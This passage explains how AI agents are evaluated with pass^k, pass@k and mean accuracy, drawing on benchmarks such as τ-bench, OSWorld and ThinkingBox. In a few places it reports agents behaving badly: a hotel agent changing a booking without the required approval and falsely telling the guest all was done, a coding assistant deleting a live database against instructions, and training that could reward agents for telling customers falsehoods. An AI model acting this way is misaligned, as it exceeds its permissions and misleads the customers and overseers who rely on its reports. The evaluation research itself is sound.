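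Ordinary services don't necessarily have these protections, so setting the temperature to 0 may still leave a lot of variation. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), both the agent and the simulated customer ran at temperature 0, but GPT-4.1 still both passed and failed 30% of the 50 airline tasks in only three runs of each.

### The same model from different hosts

When several companies host the same open-weight model, the results can differ far more than rounding would explain. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, and scores ranged from below 40% to around 80%. The causes included limits on how many requests a user could send, empty or cut-off answers, lower token limits than advertised, and settings that did not reach the model correctly.

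These faults affect pass^k in different ways. A low token limit might cut off the same long answer every time, so the task always fails. An overloaded server might occasionally return an empty answer, which produces mixed results. Some users reach models through an aggregator, a service that passes requests to different hosts. If half of the requests go to a host that always cuts off the answer, a question the model would otherwise always get right has a success probability of 0.5.

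A tester can detect much of this by recording the host and counting empty and cut-off answers separately. Whether to count them as failures depends on the purpose of the test. A shop that buys the service has to deal with them, but they aren't evidence that the model reasons badly.

### Customers and screens that change

In conversations, the other speaker's replies are another source of variation. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues' test of business tasks, the simulated customer's opening message is fixed, but its later replies can vary. Li and colleagues therefore describe their results as measuring how well an agent handles a range of conversations, not how well it repeats one fixed dialogue.

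The test should include this variation because real customers also choose different words, but it should not include invented facts, which can make a task impossible. AI judges checked 19,390 replies for invented facts and flagged 6.3%, with rates from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Many of the flags were doubtful, but such a wide range suggests that the agent's questions affect how often the customer invents facts.

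The look of a computer's screen can also change while the task stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested the effect of such changes on OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs and web browsers. It ran each task three times in the same environment. For a second set of three, it kept the first run and added two in environments that looked slightly different but worked the same way.

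| Model | Mean, same environment | Mean, changed | Pass^3, same environment | Pass^3, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^3 fell by about twice as many points as mean accuracy, though the drop was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that always shows the same screen may therefore overestimate how reliable an agent will be on other people's computers.

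### How early differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 attempts across 12 set-ups, which combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures. Scores moved by 2 to 6 points between unchanged runs of the same set-up. The models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for programming (DeepSWE-preview), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in both R2E-Gym and the simpler nano-agent, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0.

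The scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Two of the set-ups show the pattern.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

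No single temperature is best for all models. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature 0 without becoming noticeably steadier, while Devstral-2's mean in nano-agent was almost the same at temperature 0.2 (63.5%) and temperature 0 (63.8%).

Results on individual tasks change much more between runs than the overall scores do, because most gains and losses cancel out in the average. The median standard deviation of the overall score between runs was 1.5 points. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of that size on 500 tasks means that two runs differ on about 22% of them, or more than 100 tasks.

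Pass^k makes the inconsistency easier to see. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a mean accuracy of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, respectively. DeepSWE-preview's best and worst cases, pass@5 and pass^5, are 37.4 points apart. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest such gap, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

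Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs based on the size of the improvement a tester wants to detect. With typical variation, a tester needs about nine runs of the whole test per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement in mean accuracy, and 36 for a one-point improvement.

They also compared the text of pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The runs diverged later at temperature 0, but still usually within the first 1% of their length.

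A small difference between two runs can change the result. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. It ran twice at temperature 0, and the two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then planned to "search for" the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

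But an early difference doesn't usually decide the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet on most tasks both runs succeed or both fail. Two runs can reach the same correct program in different ways. The risk is that the agent makes a bad choice and doesn't later notice and correct it, as with the badly placed change in the Django example.

Longer tasks offer more chances for such a mistake. If a job has 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the job, about 61% of runs will succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to increase with task length, but they infer this from how early the runs diverge rather than from comparing short and long tasks.

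### When the test is at fault

An agent can also look inconsistent because of a flaw in the test. Suppose an airline customer asks for "an earlier flight" and two flights fit, but the answer key accepts only one. Either choice is sensible, yet an agent that varies between them will pass some runs and fail others. If the answer key instead wrongly requires a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy will fail every time.

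τ-bench's airline tasks contain both kinds of fault. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the other 24 have answer keys with errors such as wrong passenger details. Others have keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous instructions, or dates in the past that make the requested change impossible. Yao and colleagues used all 50 tasks, so GPT-4o's 35.2% mean accuracy at the airline partly reflects these faults.

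Only some types of fault create a gap between mean accuracy and pass^k. The table shows what a perfect agent would score if all 24 faulty tasks had the same type of fault and the other 26 had none.

| Fault in the 24 tasks | Mean accuracy | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is always wrong | 52% | 52% |
| The instructions are ambiguous, and half of the runs match the key | 76% | 52.2% |
| The grader wrongly fails one correct run in ten | 95.2% | 72.7% |

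A wrong answer key makes the perfect agent look consistent but unable to do nearly half of the tasks, while an erratic grader makes it look capable of almost all of them but unreliable. Some faults can favour a worse agent. If the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that sometimes ignores the policy will score higher than one that always follows it.

Testers can check a grader by giving it the same finished work several times, as Koc and colleagues did. To find ambiguous instructions, someone has to read the tasks that had both passed and failed runs and decide whether the failed runs were also reasonable. Someone also has to review the tasks that every strong agent fails, because the answer key may be wrong.

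### Why identical output doesn't correct mistakes

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tested whether removing random choices makes agents more reliable. Three smaller models ran at temperature 0 with batch-invariant routines. In a further test, each model also wrote a plan for each task and followed it in every run. Each cell below gives mean accuracy, then pass^3.

| Model | Usual random choices | No random choices | No random choices, fixed plan |
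|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Removing random choices helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but made Qwen-3VL-8B less accurate and less consistent. The fixed plan reversed most of Qwen-3VL-8B's loss but also much of UI-TARS-1.5's gain. Pass^3 stayed below mean accuracy for every model. The two scores would have been equal if the output and the environment had been identical in every run, so something else must have varied, perhaps how quickly a program loaded.

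If a model produces the same output in the same environment on every run, it either always succeeds or always fails at each task, so mean accuracy, pass^k and pass@k are all equal.

Fixing the random seed can raise pass^k without making the model any better. The hypothetical Model A has a 0.8 chance of solving each task. With a fixed seed, each task gets the same result on every run, so on average 80% of the tasks always succeed and the other 20% always fail. Pass^8 rises from 16.8% to 80%, but mean accuracy stays at 80%.

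The higher pass^8 applies only if the input never changes. A customer might write "refund, please" instead of "I'd like a refund", which changes the model's probabilities and can change the result. If eight customers word the request differently and the model has an independent 0.8 chance of success with each, it still has a 16.8% chance of serving all eight correctly. To measure this, the tester has to vary the wording, because repeating one request with a fixed seed would only show whether that request works.

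If a model gives identical output on every attempt, a developer can replay a failed run exactly to find the fault, but simple retries and majority voting don't help.

### Clearer instructions, retries and plans

In the computer-use study, the researchers rewrote the tasks to make clear what the scoring program would check, which raised both mean accuracy and pass^3. They separately tested retries on the original tasks. After a failed attempt, an agent could try again up to five times, either without specific feedback or with a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong.

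They also used earlier runs to write plans. Starting from the clearer instructions, software examined several attempts at a task, noted what had worked and what had failed, and gave the agent a plan for its next runs. It then used those runs to revise the plan. Each cell again gives mean accuracy followed by pass^3.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
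| Clearer instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Retries without specific feedback | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan | 71.0%, 61.8% | 71.3%, 63.2% | 56.7%, 43.5% |
| Clearer instructions and a revised plan | 72.5%, 65.1% | 73.0%, 66.2% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

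The same remedy can affect mean accuracy and pass^k by different amounts. For Kimi 2.5, clearer instructions raised mean accuracy by 4.7 points and pass^3 by 2.5. Adding a plan then raised mean accuracy by 1.2 points and pass^3 by 5.3. Someone who looked only at the mean might dismiss the plan, although it made the agent noticeably more dependable.

Plans didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell by 4.1 points with the first plan and was still slightly below its starting level with the revised plan. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks with code whose effects weren't visible on the screen, so the plans were based on incomplete information.

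Retries with an explanation gave the highest pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, but they would be hard to reproduce in practice. The simulated user had access to the scoring results, and even the plain retries required knowing that an attempt had failed. The clearer instructions also drew on the scoring program. A company could write better instructions and let an agent ask questions, but it usually won't have a program that can check whether the answer is right.

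### Checking an action before it happens

A company can instead check an agent's proposed action before any records change. *Think Before You Act* tested such a system, JevAct. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's policy into code and yes-or-no questions. For a flight cancellation, the questions include whether the booking is less than 24 hours old and whether the customer has confirmed.

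When the agent proposes a change, the code checks facts such as dates and amounts. A separate model, Kev, answers the questions that depend on the conversation. Kev returns probabilities rather than written answers, and the system treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or lower. If the change appears to break the policy, the agent gets an explanation and up to two chances to revise it. After that, its next proposal goes through without another check, so the system can't guarantee that the agent will follow the policy.

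In telecom support, JevAct also checks whether the agent is transferring the customer to a human too soon. Kev looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent still needs to try. Pass^3 rose for all eight agents in this test, by an average of 16.9 points. Mean accuracy is available for four of them.

| Agent | Mean without JevAct | Mean with JevAct | Pass^3 without JevAct | Pass^3 with JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
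| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% | 49.7% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.4% | 93.6% | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.4% | 75.1% | 28.9% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.5% | 85.7% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

GPT-4.1's mean accuracy nearly doubled, but its pass^3 rose by only six points, so most of its new successes were on tasks it still failed in at least one run. Claude Opus 4.6 became much more dependable, gaining more in pass^3 than in mean accuracy.

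The benefits were smaller elsewhere. On 50 airline tasks, pass^3 rose for four agents and fell for two. On BFCL, a test of calling software tools with fixed user messages, pass^3 rose for all nine agents, by 0.1 to 9.6 points. But for five of them, pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, fell. For example, gpt-oss-120b became more consistent, with pass^3 rising from 39.9% to 47.6%, but its pass@3 fell from 57.8% to 54.2%.

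Some of the gain may come simply from giving the agent another chance to think. In a separate airline test, sending back every proposed change once raised GPT-4.1's pass^3 only from 26% to 28%, while the full system raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, however, both methods raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%.

The telecom results also depended on the simulated customer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 in that role, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −7.9 to +4.4. A company therefore can't assume the gains in the table would carry over to its own customers. The checks can also miss mistakes that don't break the policy, such as changing something the customer didn't ask for. Of 101 incorrect changes the researchers examined, 42 failed none of the questions.

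### Training on the final records

Li and colleagues used ThinkingBox to train models as well as test them. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks that weren't in the benchmark, using a form of *reinforcement learning*. The model attempted each task several times, and a run earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the checks and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the choices in successful runs more likely and those in unsuccessful runs less likely.

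The method compares eight runs of the same task, so the model learns nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail. Li and colleagues replaced these groups of runs and left out tasks with an estimated success rate below 8% or at least 90%. So the tasks whose varying results lower pass^k are also the ones the model can learn from.

Mean accuracy on the 507 benchmark tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8% after training. Kundu and Milletarì (2026) report in *ThinkingBox* that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107, or from 7.5% to 21.1% of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 102 tasks in every run. (Li and colleagues' published pass^20 for the original model is 10.9% because they used the shortcut formula.)

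Training rewarded only single successful runs, yet it raised pass^20 by more points than it raised mean accuracy. A modest improvement on a task the model already does well can have this effect. If the model's success rate on a task rises eight points, from 90% to 98%, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row rises from 12% to 67%.

In an example from Kundu and Milletarì, a hotel guest wants to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval under hotel policy. In 15 of 20 runs, the original model made the change without approval, refunded money and told the guest that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 runs.

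The model still fails at least one run on 400 of the 507 tasks. The improvement in mean accuracy ranged from four points at the shop to 14.5 points at the bank's support desk. If the training tasks, like most of the benchmark, check only the final records, an agent can also earn full reward while telling the customer something false.

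## When is pass^k the right measure, and when does it mislead?

Pass^k is the right measure when the same task comes up repeatedly and has to succeed every time. It misleads when used to predict how many of many different requests will fail, because that depends on mean accuracy. Pass@k is better when someone can make several attempts and reliably pick a good one.

### Jobs that must succeed every time

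Suppose an agent pays a shop's suppliers every weekday evening. The shop can't easily recover money sent to the wrong supplier, and nobody checks the payments until the weekend. The owner needs to know how likely the agent is to make every payment correctly on all five evenings, which is pass^5.

Published arguments for pass^k concern tasks where one failure matters even if other attempts would succeed. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help run and maintain industrial equipment, uses pass^k because retries are impractical in that work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass^k for agents that work unsupervised, and pass@k for writing code or generating ideas, where a person can choose the best of several results. A single failure can also do damage that later successes don't repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of Replit's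 coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

These features justify a k above 1 only if the job recurs. For jobs attempted once, mean accuracy is enough. *AssetOpsBench* reports it by default, as pass^1.

Pass^k is also useful for checking whether a software update has made an agent less reliable. Anthropic recommends continuously running a set of tasks that the agent already passes close to 100% of the time, to catch any decline. Pass^k makes small declines easier to see. If the success rate on every task falls from 99% to 97%, mean accuracy drops by two points, but pass^8 drops from 92% to 78%. Pass^k also magnifies chance differences, so a drop in pass^8 still needs a margin of error.

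### Brooker's argument against pass@k

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". He compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that succeeds on only one number. The die succeeds on 5% of rolls, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. A person who tries an agent ten times and gets one good result will think the agent is useless. Brooker wants testers to use pass@k rarely and to justify it every time.

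His criticism is strongest for tests that a model can pass by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@20 of 99.7%.

The main counterargument is that some users can try many times and keep only the successes. Brooker accepts this for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no people in the loop, where a modest increase in cost can greatly reduce the failure rate. In an Oxford thesis, Brown (2025) found that the small model Llama-8b, given repeated attempts, could beat a single attempt by GPT-4o on every automatically checked set of tasks studied.

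Pass@k describes a customer's experience only if the customer can tell good answers from bad ones as well as the benchmark's scoring program can. That program, if it works properly, identifies every success, but a customer asking for legal advice has no such program.

Pass@k is also useful in research because a large k helps show whether a model can solve a task at all. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it to study what models gain from reinforcement learning. Milletarì and Kundu applied the same idea to the version of Qwen3.8-27B trained on business tasks. Training raised its mean accuracy and pass^20 but hardly changed its pass@20, which means the model had mostly become more dependable at tasks it could already do. Neither mean accuracy nor pass^20 alone would have shown this. However, pass@k describes only the current model, so it doesn't show a limit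 on what further training could achieve.

Brooker criticizes pass@k because a large k can make a poor system look excellent. Pass^k has the opposite problem, since a large k can make a good system look hopeless. If the die instead fails on only one number, it succeeds on 95% of rolls, but its pass^25 is 28% and its pass^100 is 0.6%.

### 10,000 different requests

The strongest objection to pass^k is that a company can expect the same number of failures from two models with very different scores. Suppose Model A has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while Model B always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Pass^8 is 16.8% for Model A and 80% for Model B. But if each model handles 10,000 different requests once, and the requests have the same mix as the test, each should fail about 2,000 times.

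If the requests are independent, the number of failures also has the same standard deviation, 40, for both models.

Both models are also equally likely to serve several different customers correctly. For eight independently chosen requests, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that pass^8 describes eight users in a row, but it could do so only if all eight brought the same task.

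Using pass^k to plan staffing can therefore lead a company to pay for more staff than it needs. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* suggests that the measure helps companies estimate how many requests will need a person. If an agent handles 70% of requests correctly, about 3,000 out of 10,000 will need a person. If the agent is equally likely to succeed on every request, its pass^3 is 34.3%, and a manager who mistook that for the share of requests it could handle would plan for 6,570 requests to need a person.

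The objection is right about the total number of failures, but two models with the same total can differ in how easily their owner can avoid or correct those failures.

### What consistency changes

If a model fails on recognisable kinds of request, a company can send those requests to people. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 2,000 requests that Model B can't handle and wrongly diverts 5% of the other 8,000. People then receive 2,200 requests, and Model B fails on 200 of the rest. Model A has no difficult kind of request to filter out, so sending 2,200 of its requests to people would still leave about 1,560 failures.

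With a reliable checker, the less consistent model is better to retry. If the owner allows up to three attempts, Model A's failures fall from 2,000 to 400 after the second attempt and 80 after the third, while Model B still fails on the same 2,000 requests.

| Arrangement for 10,000 requests | Failures left, Model A | Failures left, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Filter sends 2,200 requests to people | 1,560 | 200 |
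| Up to three attempts with a perfect checker | 80 | 2,000 |

Model A also needs fewer attempts per request, an average of 1.24 compared with 1.4 for Model B. But retries are practical only if the checker can reject a bad result before it takes effect, or if someone can undo it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that retries can also be undesirable for long tasks, which use a lot of time and computing power.

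An unreliable checker can make retries harmful. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of bad results and judges each attempt independently. With one attempt per request, it lets through about 200 bad results from either model. With up to three attempts, it lets through about 242 from Model A and 542 from Model B. Model B's figure is higher because each retry of an impossible task produces another bad result that the checker might accept.

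Consistency also affects what a company can learn from a pilot. Suppose the company tries a model once on each of 200 recurring jobs and keeps using it for the 160 where it succeeds. Model B will succeed at all 160 the next time, but Model A will succeed at only about 128.

However, a pilot that covers only a few kinds of job gives a less precise estimate of Model B's overall success rate than of Model A's. If the company tries ten jobs 100 times each, the standard error of that estimate is 1.3 points for Model A and 12.6 points for Model B, because Model B's result depends almost entirely on which ten jobs the company chose.

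Model B can also fail many customers at once. If a product recall brings 1,000 customers with the same request on one day, Model A will fail about 200 of them, while Model B will either serve all 1,000 correctly or fail them all.

### How large should k be?

Critics can fairly call the choice of k arbitrary when a study doesn't explain it, because the same agent can score well at a small k and badly at a large one.

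One solution is to match k to how people will use the agent. The shop that pays its suppliers on five evenings between checks needs pass^5. If it started checking every evening, it could correct each failure before the next run, and mean accuracy would be more useful.

A benchmark with many possible uses has no natural k, so its developers have another reason to publish the number of successes for each task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, reports the average score, pass@k and pass^k, and describes the last two as upper and lower bounds on performance. These bounds apply only to the chosen k, because pass^k usually falls further as k grows.

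### People rarely repeat the exact same request

Another objection is that customers don't send the same request eight times in the same words. Some jobs, such as a scheduled report, do repeat exactly, but most conversations don't. Testing with identical repeats can make a model look more dependable than it will be in practice.

Yao and colleagues partly avoided this problem in τ-bench, where the simulated customer can word the same request differently in each run.

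*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reruns tasks with different wording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", and divides the new mean accuracy by the old one. Scores above 1 count as 1. But a model could fail 20 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 20 others with the new wording, and still get a perfect score. On those 40 tasks, the result would depend on which words the customer chose. Requiring success on every wording of a task would count all 40 as failures.

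### Minor and serious failures

Pass^k counts all failed runs equally, whether the model misspelt a name in a support ticket or paid the wrong person. Mean accuracy and pass@k have the same weakness, so this isn't a reason to prefer either of them to pass^k.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores the severity of rule violations separately, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. It combines frequency and severity into a safety score but leaves that score out of its overall reliability average, which is sensible because even a severity-weighted average can hide serious harm. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

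A tester can calculate two versions of pass^k, one that requires complete success and one that requires only that the agent never does anything seriously harmful. An agent that asks a person for help too often would score low on the first but high on the second.

When scores allow partial credit, the tester also has to decide how good a result must be to pass. *Claw-Eval* uses a threshold of 0.75. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models by pass^3, but raising it to 0.90 changed the ranking more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order).

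### Repeating a job and taking more steps

Brooker also prefers pass^k because people ask agents to carry out several steps and are happy only when all of them work. But k successive steps in a job are different from k repeats of the whole job, which each start afresh. Each step starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind, and some steps are harder than others.

Suppose a job has ten steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and any mistake ruins the job. The agent's per-task success probability, p, is then 60%, and pass^3, the chance that three attempts at the job all succeed, is 21%. If the agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, p rises to 78%. Repeating one step on its own wouldn't reveal this ability to recover.

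A tester therefore has to give an agent long jobs to find out how well it handles them. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, did this with 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and ran ten open-weight models three times on each task. The table gives mean accuracy for all tasks, then the average share of the work that the models completed in each field, weighted by the importance of each part.

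| Time a person would need | Mean accuracy | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 59% | 72% | 69% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 57% | 59% | 66% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 44% | 63% | 71% |

In some fields, the time a task takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for the models. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This may explain why the models did nearly as well on the longest document tasks as on the shortest.

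Results on short tasks didn't reliably predict results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar mean accuracies on the shortest tasks, 75.8% and 74.7%. On the longest, Qwen3 30B scored 34.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.5%.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster than it would if each step had an independent chance of failure, but this doesn't hold in general. They treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the tasks in this group, but it solved only 22.2%. By the same rule, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and average accuracy didn't fall further on the longest tasks.

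The researchers defined pass^k and ran each task three times, but their main results are for mean accuracy. These results show that models succeed less often on longer tasks, but not how much less likely a model is to repeat a success on those tasks.

### Safety tests

Pass^k is a better measure than the average refusal rate when a model must refuse a dangerous request every time. A model that refuses on 99% of calls has a 37% chance of refusing 100 times in a row, so someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Like a developer with automatic tests, this person needs only one usable answer and can easily recognise it. The tester should therefore count a refusal as a success and set k to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

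*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared the results of running each prompt a few times and many times. The study tested GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models on about 225 prompts from a benchmark of risks identified in regulations and policies. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

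The extra runs revealed prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered under the same settings. Some models that had looked similar in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate took 20 to 50 runs to stabilize.

Tests that run each prompt only a few times underestimate how many prompts can cause a failure. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in three runs 86% of the time, but in 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate how often models fail, but three runs per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Broadwater's rates also don't apply to current leading models, because the models tested are old or small by late-2026 standards and the failures include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones.

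*The Instability of Safety* (2025) shows how far an average can differ from an all-runs score. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations. The model refused in 83.1% of responses, but its decision changed at least once on 32% of the prompts, so it refused every time on at most 68%. The choice of AI judge affected the result, and a different judge found changes on 27.3% of prompts.

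A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on this kind of test, so the tester also needs harmless requests that the model should answer. Anthropic similarly advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't.

Pass^k can be misleading for rare harmful actions when k is small. If an agent deletes important files in one run out of 1,000, its chance of ten safe runs in a row is 99%. But over 10,000 runs it will delete files ten times on average, and it will almost certainly do so at least once. A more useful measure is the chance of at least one harmful action over the number of runs expected in real use. This has the same formula as pass@k, with the harmful action counted as the "success".

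A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful action that happens once in 1,000 runs. The runs also need to cover situations where the action could occur, since repeating one harmless task 3,000 times would reveal very little.

### Choosing a measure

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting mean accuracy, pass@k and pass^k together, which makes sense when a test's developer doesn't know how readers will use the model. For a particular use, one measure usually fits best.

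| Situation | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Many different requests, with one attempt at each | Mean accuracy |
| The same job recurs, and every result must be right | Pass^k, with k set to the number of repeats between checks |
| A dependable check can select a good result before it takes effect | Pass@k, with k set to the number of affordable attempts |
| Researchers want to know whether a model can do a task at all | Pass@k with a large k, on tasks that are hard to guess |
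| An update must not break tasks that already work | Pass^k on those tasks, with successes listed for each task |
| Customers word the same request differently | Pass^k across different wordings |
| The product acts on a majority vote | Mean accuracy or pass^k of the voted answers |
| A job has many steps | Mean accuracy on complete jobs of that length, and pass^k if the job recurs |
| Some failures are much worse than others | A separate failure rate for each level of severity |
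| A model must refuse a dangerous request on every call | Pass^k with refusal counted as success, plus a test on harmless requests |
| A harmful action is rare but serious | Chance of at least one occurrence over the expected number of runs |
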